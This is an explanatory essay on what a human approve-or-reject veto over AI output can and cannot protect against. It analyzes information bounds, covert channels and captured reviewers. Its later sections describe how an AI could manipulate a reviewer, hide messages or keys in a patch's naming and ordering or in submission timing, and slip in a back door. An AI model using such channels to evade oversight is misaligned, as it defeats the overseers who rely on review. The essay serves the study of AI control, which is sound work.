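# What a human approve-or-reject veto over AI output can and cannot protect against

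## What an approve-or-reject reviewer does, and the four channels around the decision

Human oversight of AI covers any arrangement in which people watch what an AI system does and can step in. One of the simplest versions gives a human reviewer a veto. The AI produces something, such as software or a plan, and the reviewer can approve or block it but can't edit or replace it. Programmers who use AI coding agents make this kind of decision many times a day, whenever the agent needs permission to run a command.

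An approve-or-reject veto is attractive for AI safety because the reviewer can do so little. Even if the AI fools the reviewer or an outsider bribes them, they can only answer yes or no, which conveys at most one bit of information. But the output they approve may contain thousands of bits, and they have to read it before deciding. How much a veto protects therefore depends on which channel the harm comes through.

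### The rule

The AI submits an output *y*. The reviewer reads it and returns a verdict *v*, which is either approve or reject. If the reviewer approves, *y* goes out exactly as the AI wrote it. If the reviewer rejects it, a default outcome follows, such as the old software staying in place or the command not running.

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems in which people and machines make decisions together, write the reviewer's part as a function:

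ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z × F_M → {accept, reject}

Here X is the set of inputs the machine might face, Y_M the set of outputs it might give, Z the reviewer's own expertise and F_M the set of models the machine might be running. Many reviewers have no access to the model or ignore it, so the last term drops out for them. The set to the right of the arrow always has two elements, however large the sets on the left are.

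The survey's reviewer has slightly more power than someone who can only veto, because after a rejection the human's own answer replaces the machine's. In the survey's running example, a moderator checks whether a machine has labelled a forum message correctly. The extra power hardly matters there, since rejecting one of two labels amounts to choosing the other. It matters a great deal with software, because a reviewer who may substitute their own code can put anything into the product.

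A veto's value depends largely on what happens after a rejection. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov studied a principal who depends on a better-informed agent and can't use payments to steer the agent. He proved that a veto is enough to bring about any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives, provided that the principal designs the default, which is the outcome that follows a rejection. The result depends heavily on that condition. If the only alternative to a doubtful patch is to leave a known security hole open, the reviewer has little real power to reject the patch.

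When a reviewer is too busy to respond, a required approval stops the output from taking effect, while a limited period for objections lets it take effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the first a "gate" and the second a "switch". The veto in the sense used here is a gate, although Baum and Laux use the word "veto" for the switch. A gate can still fail, because a human who must approve every output and does so as a matter of routine provides no oversight, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out.

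*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring that people can interpret a system's outputs, intervene in its operation, and reverse or override what it does. A reviewer who can only approve or reject outputs lacks most of those powers.

### Four paths for information and influence

Four channels run around the decision:

1. **AI to reviewer.** The reviewer reads the output, along with any explanation that comes with it.
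2. **Reviewer to world.** The verdict determines whether the output or the default outcome takes effect.
3. **AI to world.** An approved output goes out whole, including the parts that the reviewer skimmed or misunderstood.
4. **Reviewer to AI.** The AI finds out whether its output passed, and can use that knowledge next time.

Only channels 2 and 4, which start from the reviewer, carry one bit. The veto does not limit how much the AI can write for the reviewer to read or for the world to receive.

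*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how the return path from reviewer to AI can be useful. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce an action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know how much the human values the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth +5 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot learns from the decision whether the action's value is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

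This calculation depends on a human who can tell a good action from a bad one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a human wants some files deleted. The computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI's deletion code is equally likely to be written for the old system or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Code that matches the system is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one (−5), while code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one (−1).

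If the AI always asks permission and adds no information, the human's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old, for an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the AI runs old-style code without asking. If the human also learns which system the code suits, which is one extra bit of information, they can approve exactly the code that matches, and the average rises to +2.

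Having the reviewer read less is not enough to make a veto safe, because the verdict can be no better than the information behind it, and that information arrives by the same path as any attempt to mislead. Giving the reviewer more information is not a simple fix either. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a better-informed human makes it optimal for the AI to ask permission less often.

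Both games also assume that the AI and the human want the same thing. When their interests differ, the AI gains power from choosing *what to submit*, even if everything it submits is true. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyzes a case where both the proposer and the responder are people. The proposer privately sees several workable policies and proposes one. The responder can only approve it or keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. A policy of type *x* gives the proposer *x* and the responder 2 − *x*, where *x* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A policy picked at random is therefore worth 1 to each side on average, so a responder who can't evaluate it should still approve it.

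A proposer with K policies to choose from can pick the one with the largest *x*, which averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For three policies that is 1.83, which leaves the responder a small gain. For four it is 2.08, and blind approval now loses on average. A chance that the responder can judge the proposal helps, but only partly. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance of an informed responder, the proposer puts forward something good for both sides about 84% of the time, yet only 34% of proposals pass. If uninformed responders always said yes, the proposer would exploit them too often, so in equilibrium they approve only about one proposal in six. Under distrust, a veto can therefore let bad outputs through and also lead a sensible reviewer to reject good ones.

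A rejected proposer may also return with a different proposal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) extends Romer and Rosenthal's standard 1978 model of the veto to a proposer who doesn't know what the veto-holder wants. The proposer learns something about the veto-holder's preferences from each rejection and adjusts the next proposal accordingly.

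### Measuring the width of a channel

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits distinguish four possibilities, and *k* bits distinguish 2^*k*. Picking out one item among 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024.

Most outcomes aren't equally likely, and for those the usual measure is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred. For an event with probability *p* that either happens or doesn't, the formula is

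H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a two-sided coin can have. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training AI models with pass-or-fail rewards, gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits when two attempts in eight succeed and about 0.54 bits when one in eight does. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has an entropy of 0.19 bits.

That last coin resembles a real reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. At that rate, an approval carries about 0.04 bits and a rejection about 5. (The one-bit ceiling applies to the average over both verdicts, so a rare verdict can exceed it.) Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which raises the entropy of the verdict to 0.96 bits.

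*Min-entropy* measures how hard a secret is to guess. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance of guessing correctly on the first try. For a fair coin it is 1 bit, and for one choice among 1,024 equally likely options it is 10 bits, the same as the entropy. The two measures differ when one outcome is more likely than the others. For the 97% coin, min-entropy is only 0.04 bits. If a user's password is "password" half the time and otherwise one of 1,024 random strings, the entropy is 6 bits but the min-entropy is 1 bit, because a thief who tries "password" first gets in half the time. Min-entropy is therefore the measure to use for protecting secrets.

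*Channel capacity* is the highest long-run rate at which information can pass reliably. A wire that delivers one binary digit per use has a capacity of 1 bit per use. If noise flips 11% of the digits at random, the capacity falls to about half a bit, because the sender must use the rest to guard against errors.

One caution about all of these numbers is that an unpredictable verdict may not be informative. A reviewer who flips a fair coin over every submission produces a full bit of entropy each time but no information about the submission. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a related point about the human labels that developers use to train AI, which can have high entropy yet carry almost no information about what the labeler would think after reflection.

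The number of bits a decision conveys also doesn't measure its consequences. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight training runs conveys at most three. But a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one, according to the same passage.

### One patch a day

For example, an AI might maintain a company's software and submit one patch (a set of changes to the code) every day. A human reviewer approves or rejects each patch. Rejecting a patch leaves the existing code unchanged.

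A programmer can write the same fix in many ways by varying the names of variables, the order of independent steps, and the wording of comments. Suppose this freedom amounts to 1,000 bits per patch, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The AI could then submit any of 2^1,000 versions, a number with 302 digits, and all of them would work equally well. A one-line fix would offer far less freedom, and a large rewrite could offer more.

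| Channel | What passes along it | Width per patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI to reviewer | The patch and any explanation | 1,000 bits or more |
| 2. Reviewer to world | The verdict | At most 1 bit |
| 3. AI to world | The patch, if the reviewer approves it | 1,000 bits or more; none after a rejection |
| 4. Reviewer to AI | The verdict, once the AI learns it | At most 1 bit; 0.19 on average if 97% of patches pass |

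The widths for the AI's side measure how much the AI could vary its output, and a reviewer will take in only part of that variation. An approved patch goes out in full, however much of it the reviewer took in.

The one-bit entries hold only if the AI receives nothing but the verdict. Many real review systems also invite comments, which can carry far more information back to the AI. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares the kinds of feedback that a model can learn from. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to about 17,600. Sensible English uses only a fraction of that maximum, but even a small fraction is hundreds of bits. Even without comments, the time at which the verdict arrives may convey information. Security researchers use the term "covert channel" for a path that carries information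 although nobody designed it to.

The phrase "low bandwidth" turns up in this field for three quite different restrictions:

- A one-bit verdict restricts what the *reviewer* can send.
- A low-bandwidth oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed, restricts the *AI* to a short list of answers that people have vetted beforehand.
- A low-bandwidth overseer, an idea from Paul Christiano's *universality and security amplification*, sees only small pieces of a task, which restricts what can *reach* the reviewer.

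A veto on its own only limits the verdict to one bit. The AI in the example can still output 1,000 bits, and the reviewer still has to read them.

That leaves room for three threats. The most obvious is a bad output that passes because the reviewer misses a flaw in the patch. The second is manipulation of the reviewer, where the AI words the patch or its explanation to get the verdict it wants, whatever the merits of the code. The third is hidden information. A patch can work perfectly and still contain a message for someone outside the company, encoded in its choice of names and ordering. The 1,000 spare bits could hold a 256-bit encryption key three times over, and a reviewer who judged the patch only on how well it works would have no reason to reject it.

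## The limit that counting verdicts provides

Suppose the person who reviews the daily patches knows the secret key the company uses to sign its software, and the AI does not. The reviewer's verdicts could give the AI hints about the key, either because someone bribed the reviewer to send them or because the AI found a kind of patch that the reviewer approves only when the key has a certain property. In both cases, the number of verdicts limits how much the hints can help the AI.

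### The bound and its proof

Take any event that depends on what the AI knows, such as the AI naming the key correctly. Let *p* be the AI's best chance of bringing it about without seeing any verdicts. After *k* verdicts, its chance is at most

2^*k* × *p*

To see why, imagine a second copy of the AI that has no contact with the reviewer. Whenever it needs a verdict, it tosses a fair coin and treats heads as approval and tails as rejection. Each toss has a one-half chance of matching the real reviewer's verdict, so all *k* tosses match with probability 2^−*k*. This holds whatever rule the reviewer follows, because the tosses are independent of the key. When all the tosses match, the second copy has received the same information as the first, so it acts the same way.

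So if the first copy succeeds with probability *q*, the second succeeds with probability at least 2^−*k* × *q*. But the second copy received no verdicts, so its probability of success is at most *p*. Therefore 2^−*k* × *q* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ 2^*k* × *p*.

The proof still holds if the AI chooses each patch based on earlier verdicts, a situation statisticians study as adaptive data analysis. As long as the coins have matched so far, both copies submit the same next patch. The proof also holds however intelligent the AI is, because *p* already accounts for everything it can work out alone.

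The argument also works for records that aren't strings of yes and no. If the AI could end up with any one of *m* possible records, the second copy picks one at random and is right with probability 1/*m*. The factor is then *m*, which equals 2^*k* when the records are sequences of *k* yes-or-no verdicts and every sequence is possible.

### The same limit in bits

Each doubling of the chance of guessing a secret lowers its min-entropy by one bit, so multiplying the chance by 2^*k* lowers it by *k* bits. On average, *k* verdicts can lower a secret's min-entropy by at most *k* bits.

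In *Fuzzy Extractors*, a 2008 paper on turning fingerprints and other noisy measurements into cryptographic keys, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues proved that an observation with at most 2^λ possible values reduces a secret's "average min-entropy" by at most λ bits. They calculate this quantity by averaging the chance of a correct guess over all the observations, then taking the logarithm.

The result depends on whether the adversary's chances of guessing the secret are averaged before or after they are converted to entropy. In their example, an adversary sees a string that half the time equals a 1,000-bit secret and otherwise is unrelated to it. Averaging the two entropies, 0 and 1,000, gives 500 bits, which looks safe, yet the adversary can guess the secret about half the time. Averaging the chances first gives slightly less than 1 bit, which reflects the actual risk.

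A particular record of verdicts can reveal more than *k* bits, but only if that record is unlikely to occur. A reviewer who rejects a patch only if a 128-bit key has one specific value would reveal the whole key by rejecting, but the chance of that is 1 in 2^128. Dodis and colleagues also bounded this risk. Their result implies that when an AI sees 20 verdicts, there is at most a 1 in 1,024 chance that the record leaves it with fewer than 98 of the original 128 bits of uncertainty about the key.

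Password checks show that the bound can't be tightened in general. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers a program that checks guesses against a random 64-bit password. The answer is almost always no, so its entropy is only about 3.5 × 10^−18 bits, but measured by min-entropy, the same check leaks a full bit. A thief who can test one password before committing to an answer has two tries instead of one, which doubles the chance of success from 2^−64 to 2^−63.

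### Three cases

Twenty verdicts can multiply an AI's chance of success by at most 2^20, or about a million. If the AI is trying to guess a random 128-bit key, its chance rises from 2^−128 to at most 2^−108, or about 3 in 10^33, which is still negligible.

If an event already had a chance of 1 in 1,000, the same twenty verdicts give a bound of about 1,049, which limits nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Ten verdicts are enough to push the bound above 1, since 2^10 is 1,024. The verdicts don't necessarily make the event certain, but counting them no longer rules that out.

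Many of the harms people fear from AI are closer to the second case than the first. The designer of a key knows *p* because they choose the key's length, but nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that an AI will find its own way around a company's defenses. If that chance is one in a hundred, the bound guarantees nothing after seven verdicts.

In the third case, rejections are rare. Suppose the AI submits 100 patches and a rule guarantees that at most 2 are rejected. There is 1 possible record with no rejections, 100 with one, and 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 with two. That makes 5,051 possible records, so the verdicts carry at most log₂ 5,051 ≈ 12.3 bits in total, compared with the limit of 100 bits from counting verdicts alone.

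The reduction is real only if something enforces the limit on rejections. Anthropic reports a high approval rate for its coding agent, but that rate describes ordinary users, and a bribed reviewer could start rejecting more often at any time. Forcing the reviewer to approve everything after a second rejection would take away the veto, so a safer rule would be to halt the AI's work at the third rejection. Records that end in a third rejection add 161,700 possibilities, for a total of 166,751, or about 17.3 bits. That is still far below 100 bits, and the reviewer never has to release a patch they think is bad.

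Counting verdicts can also overstate a leak considerably. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example of ten small noisy channels side by side, where a worst-case bound allows a leak of 4.11 bits but the actual leak, for the secret in question, is 0.13 bits. A full count of verdicts therefore gives an upper limit on the leak. A reviewer who knows nothing about the key leaks nothing about it, however many verdicts they give.

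### Where the result comes from

Cryptographers needed bounds of this kind because real devices leak information. A chip's running time or power use can depend on its secret key, and nobody can list every such leak in advance, so they proved security against any kind of leak below a certain size. The attacker in these models chooses what to learn about the key, so the proofs cover even the most damaging leak of that size.

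The *bounded retrieval model*, which dates from 2006, sets a single limit on how much of a secret key can leak over a system's lifetime. Its typical attacker is a computer virus that can send out a lot of data before anyone notices. The defense is to make the key larger than anything the virus could send, while honest users read only a small part of it at a time. *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model* (Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, 2009) surveys this work and describes the leak as an oracle that answers up to ℓ yes-or-no questions about the key and ignores all later ones. A reviewer who can give only a fixed number of verdicts is almost exactly this kind of oracle.

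Alwen and colleagues use the guessing argument to show that every one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) stays hard to reverse after a very small leak. They also give an example of how a larger leak can break one. A function may take a long key but use only a short stretch of it, so an attacker who learns that stretch has broken the function. All 128 bits in the first case above must therefore be bits that the attacker has to guess.

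Dziembowski and Pietrzak (2008), in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, built a stream cipher that stays secure even if the total leak is unlimited. A stream cipher stretches a short key into a long run of random-looking output. In every round, the attacker picks any function of the data that the cipher is using and receives λ bits of the result. The cipher's security depends on it repeatedly replacing its internal state, and on the assumption that memory it isn't using doesn't leak. The factor of 2^λ appears here too, because for each extra bit that may leak per round, the random-number generator inside the cipher has to be twice as hard to tell from true randomness.

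Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2009), in *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks*, started from an experiment in which researchers recovered keys from memory chips after the power had gone off. They proved that Oded Regev's existing encryption scheme stays secure even if an attacker learns up to *N* / (10 log *N*) bits about its *N*-bit key. The attacker may ask one question after another, but the paper points out that the series is equivalent to a single function with a longer answer.

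Their paper also sketches a version of the guessing proof, which they credit to others, for any public-key encryption scheme. The attacker tries to tell which of two messages someone has encrypted, and can be right half the time by luck. A bound of 2^*k* × ½ would be useless, so the proof tracks the attacker's edge over one half. Guessing α leaked bits shrinks that edge by a factor of 2^α. A scheme therefore stays secure after leaking α bits if no attacker can gain even this smaller edge without the leak. Akavia and colleagues' own proof, for Regev's scheme, doesn't need this exponential margin of safety.

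Researchers in a neighboring field, *quantitative information flow*, study how much a program's visible behavior reveals about its secret inputs. They once measured this mainly with Shannon's mutual information, an average over many uses of a channel. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why that fits badly when an adversary sees only one output, or a few. In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure based on min-entropy for such cases. Boreale (2014), in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, writes it as

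leakage = log₂ (chance of a correct guess after observing / chance before)

and bounds it by log₂ *m*, where *m* is the number of different things the attacker could observe. A deterministic program reaches the bound when all secrets are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that log₂ *m* is also the limit under Shannon's measure, so that finding a program's worst leak becomes a matter of counting its possible outputs.

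An attacker may have goals other than guessing the secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, that covers any goal that can be expressed as a score for each combination of secret and action. Whatever the goal, the attacker cannot multiply their expected score by more than the worst-case factor for guessing.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same count to AI agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts. Each skill comes with a list *D* of capabilities it may use, such as reading files or connecting to the network. A gate checks every request the AI makes and either matches it to a capability on the list or refuses it. The gate has only |*D*| + 1 possible results, so each request carries at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits past it. A list of ten capabilities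 allows about 3.5 bits per request, and a list of one allows 1 bit, as a veto does. Eight requests under a ten-item list can produce 11^8, or about 214 million, different sequences of results, few enough for a computer to check them all.

That figure counts only capability names. A request to open a web page also includes an address, which can hold hundreds of bits. Metere separately lists two gaps in the guarantee that matter for human review. The AI can reveal information in an ordinary message to the user, and someone can pressure a human operator into approving a request.

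### A captured reviewer

If an outsider completely controls the reviewer, the outsider decides what every verdict conveys. Such a reviewer is the attacker the cryptographers had in mind. Even so, the reviewer can only release the patch or keep the old code.

The coin argument quantifies this limit by comparing the captured reviewer with a coin that approves each patch with probability 1/2. Over *k* patches, the chance of any given disaster under the captured reviewer is at most 2^*k* times its chance under the coin. For example, suppose releasing a single patch would cause a disaster with probability 1 in 10,000, and keeping the old code would cause one with probability 1 in a million. No reviewer can raise the risk above the sum of the two, which is twice the risk under the coin. But if the AI has hidden a back door in the patch, releasing it may be almost certain to cause the disaster,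 and a captured reviewer will release it.

The limit is more useful against a reviewer who acts as a courier. Suppose the outsider wants to get a 256-bit key to the AI. A reviewer who could write comments could send it in one comment, but one who can only approve or reject needs at least 256 patches, which takes more than eight months at one patch a day. To send one bit per patch, the reviewer would also have to reject about half of them, and a company used to approving nearly all patches would have a good chance of noticing.

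If the rules allow at most two rejections in every 100 patches, each block of 100 carries at most 12.3 bits, so the courier would need more than 2,000 days to deliver the same key.

### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The limit of 1 bit per patch holds only if the verdict is the only information that reaches the AI from the reviewer. If the AI can also tell in which minute of a given hour the verdict arrived, there are 120 possible observations per patch instead of 2, and the limit rises to 6.9 bits. Delivering all verdicts at a fixed time would remove this extra information. If the reviewer sometimes fails to answer, that adds a third possible observation and raises the limit from 1 bit to about 1.6.

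The AI must not learn from the effects of its patches either. After an approval, the new code runs on the company's machines, and an AI that reads the error logs may learn far more from them than from the verdict. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because a maintenance AI can't do much of its work without error logs.

The count has to include every verdict given while the secret matters, including verdicts from other reviewers who know the secret and verdicts given to other AI systems that can pass on what they learn. Twenty verdicts leave a 128-bit key safe, but at one patch a day, the limit no longer protects the key after 128 days. By then, a captured reviewer who approves for each 1 in the key and rejects for each 0 would have sent all of it.

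Replacing the key with a fresh random one restarts the count, much as a new internal state does for Dziembowski and Pietrzak's cipher. They also describe an attack that such a scheme has to prevent, in which an attacker who can work out a future state from the present one leaks that future state piece by piece before it comes into use. Similarly, a company that changes its signing key every month would have to keep next month's key from the reviewer, who could otherwise start sending it early.

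Even when all of this holds, the bound limits only what the AI can learn or do through the verdicts. It doesn't cover the content of what the reviewer releases, and a very short message is enough for some kinds of harm. For example, a few lines in a patch could read the signing key from the company's server and send it to a stranger. The AI could write those lines without any hints about the key, and it would need only one approval to get them released.

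## Why a few bits can still do great harm

A program that handles confidential data can leak it without sending any forbidden message. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. A tax program, for example, needs the customer's income, but the program's owner doesn't. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong result because it usually leaves no sign.

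Lampson listed six ways a program can leak data, from files and messages to the load it puts on the machine. The bill is a difficult case because the service's owner has to receive a copy, and the service can hide data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To stop the leak completely, Lampson proposed that the customer compute the bill from published prices, leaving the service only the right to reject the call. Companies buy supplies in much the same way when they send out purchase orders, though Lampson admitted that letting customers write their own bills sounds absurd.

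Lampson's early paper on covert channels contains an approve-or-reject rule in which the trusted party writes the long message and the untrusted party can only accept or refuse it. The daily patch review reverses these roles, with the untrusted AI writing the long message and the trusted reviewer accepting or refusing it. Lampson's rule is a good way to confine whoever holds the veto, which in the patch review is the human.

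Even in Lampson's version, a service that sees the data before it decides can leak one bit by refusing. Whether that bit matters depends on what the owner can learn from it or what it can trigger.

### Official limits on covert channels

Lampson suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might limit the capacity of the covert channels. The US Department of Defense (1985) set thresholds for that capacity in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that hold classified information, usually called the Orange Book. The department rated any covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted administrators to be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

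A reviewer who gives one verdict a day sends 1 bit every 86,400 seconds, which is 8,640 times slower than the auditing threshold. By this standard, the reviewer's channel is too slow to be worth recording.

The thresholds had little behind them. According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the two lower figures were "not justified based on any specific policy", and the right limit depends on what the computer holds. The guide compares two cases:

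- **Satellite images.** A system holds up to 10,000 classified pictures of farmland, each about 2 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would leak about 18 pictures an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide calls this threat negligible.
- **Encryption keys.** A system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, right at the auditing threshold, leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before anyone can finish sending it.

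The tolerable rate in the first case is five million times the rate in the second. A current US government control on covert channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, requires an estimate of each channel's maximum bandwidth, but its two clauses set no acceptable rate.

The 1993 guide also left out covert channels that only security administrators could use, on the grounds that an organization has to trust these people anyway and they usually have more effective ways to leak secrets. Similarly, a captured reviewer can tell an outsider something more easily by phone than through a pattern of rejections. Counting verdicts is useful only when the reviewer wants to tell the AI something and has no other way to reach it.

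### A channel with zero capacity that still delivers the message

Channel capacity is a long-run rate, so it can miss a short message completely. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, illustrate this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the *n*th takes 2^(*n*−1). Sending *n* bits therefore takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, and the average rate is

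*n* / (2^*n* − 1)

which approaches zero as *n* grows. The capacity of the channel is zero, yet it delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. If a tick is one second, 10 bits take about 17 minutes and 20 bits take 12 days. A 64-bit key would take about 585 billion years. So the channel is harmless to the key and wide open to any secret that fits in a few bits.

In their other example, a channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has a capacity of zero.

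Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system decide what short leaks they will tolerate, using three quantities:

- the **length** of the message in bits
- the **fidelity** with which it arrives, as a percentage
- the **time** it takes.

A 10-bit leak might be acceptable over a week but not within a second, and a message may become harmless once enough of it is garbled. The paper doesn't propose values for the number of bits, the time period or the amount of garbling, which depend on the secret.

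In the daily patches example, a company might tolerate a leak of 20 bits in 20 days if the secret is a 128-bit key. But if the secret is whether anyone is monitoring the servers tonight, it is only 1 bit long, and a single verdict can deliver it within a day without error. Limiting the length of messages can't prevent this, so the company would have to remove the channel.

Fidelity matters because adding noise is a common defense. Moskowitz and Kang analyze a database in which an update goes through only if every voter agrees, as it would with a panel of reviewers who each have a veto. A corrupt voter can signal to the person requesting the update by voting no for a 1 and yes for a 0. The requester sees a rejection whenever the corrupt voter votes no, but also when that voter votes yes and someone else objects. The system can therefore add noise to the signal by making the other voters refuse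 at random.

Suppose there are 13 other voters and each refuses 3% of the time. The standard formula for this kind of channel gives a capacity of about 0.48 bits per vote. If each refuses 20% of the time, the capacity drops to 0.03 bits. But if the requester and the suspect voter also refuse that often, an honest request needs 28 attempts on average, up from 1.6 when everyone refuses 3% of the time. Some information also still leaks. When the suspect voter votes yes, the update passes only about 5% of the time, but if it passes, the requester knows for certain that the voter voted yes.

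### Choosing the most damaging bit

The Orange Book's figures give all leaked bits equal weight. A program that leaks at random might reveal part of a customer's postcode, but a sender who thinks about consequences will send whatever does the most damage.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's bill with that kind of sender. The customer can no longer compute the bill and can only check that it looks plausible. The service and its owner are "strategic", meaning that each can reason about what the other will do. They also share enough knowledge of the world to settle on the same fact without discussing it, much as two people separated in a city might both head for the main station. If the customer's file contains one obviously damaging fact, such as a medical diagnosis or a likely loan default, both can expect the message to be about that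 fact. The channel then only has to carry the answer, which may take a single bit.

The 2^*k* bound still holds, but a blackmailer who already has a 50% chance of guessing a diagnosis correctly needs only one bit to be certain, since one bit can double that chance.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage also limits harm only if at least one of three things is true:

1. The sender is not strategic.
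2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out the same harmful fact.
3. The capacity that remains is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

An honest reviewer meets the first condition because they aren't trying to send anything, but a bribed reviewer doesn't. The second condition is hard to rely on when the reviewer and the AI share a long history of patches and verdicts, or when an outsider has given both of them a code. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models, without communicating, settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games. Those studies make shared knowledge a plausible assumption, although agreeing on a choice in a game is easier than agreeing on which secret to leak.

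The third condition is easy to meet for a long key, because a thief can do little with a small part of it. It is much harder to meet for a yes-or-no fact, especially a rare one. A diagnosis that applies to one person in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a one-bit verdict has about twelve times the capacity the condition allows.

Meeting the third condition doesn't guarantee much protection either. Suppose a diagnosis is equally likely to be present or absent, so its entropy is 1 bit, and noise flips 11% of the answers, which halves the channel's capacity. The receiver is still right 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt requires the channel to carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact, which is a stricter and safer standard. If the sender can choose what to send, meeting that standard amounts to removing the channel.

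Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is ordinary data compression, with shared knowledge serving as the codebook, but says that the danger lies in how the sender decides what to keep. Compression normally aims to preserve as much of the file as possible, whereas this sender discards almost all of it to keep the most harmful part.

Another objection is that more capable AI would help the defenders too. Schroeder de Witt replies that better monitoring mostly helps people find and narrow channels, which doesn't prevent harm if one bit is enough. Meanwhile, more capable agents get better at choosing and hiding that bit. The paper gives reasons for this imbalance but doesn't measure it. A monitor that could close a channel completely would still be valuable.

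### A password and the lock behind it

The same problem arises when a bit triggers an action instead of revealing a secret. For example, a line might carry a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so an average attempt delivers about a billionth of a bit. Once the sender has seen the password, every attempt delivers the full message, so learning 50 bits gives the sender control over a million.

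Knowing 49 of the 50 bits lets the sender succeed half the time, which is worth 500,000 bits per attempt on average. Learning the last bit is worth another 500,000. The example reaches the 2^*k* bound but does not exceed it.

The great harm a few bits can do is consistent with a theorem from physics that seems at first to conflict with it. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could have managed without looking. But entropy measures how predictable the result is, and harm depends on how much the sender influenced the result, which the theorem doesn't measure. For example, nothing ever arrives when a password is wrong, and that result is just as predictable as the arrival of a message the sender chose.

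A more serious objection is that a password's power comes from the lock. Somebody built the line and set it to open on receiving the right password, so the last bit only selects between two outcomes that other people had already prepared. A thief who learns a bank password uses money that someone else saved and a payment system that someone else built. Without locks, a few bits of knowledge would rarely have such large effects.

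The objection is right about where the power comes from, but it gives little reason to feel safer about a veto, because a review system is a lock of this kind. The AI has written the patch, and the company's release process copies any approved patch to all of its customers' machines. The reviewer's one bit adds nothing to the patch but determines whether it reaches anyone. The danger of an approval therefore depends on what it releases and how far that spreads, and a count of bits measures neither.

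### What the time of submission can carry

A patch also reaches the company at a particular time. If the AI may submit at any second in a ten-minute window, there are 600 possible moments, and its choice can carry up to

log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2 bits

which is more than nine times as much as the verdict. The reviewer can't block this information by rejecting the patch, because anyone who can see the review queue already knows when the patch arrived. At one patch a day, an AI that had learned a 256-bit key could send it to such an observer in 28 days, even if the reviewer rejected every patch.

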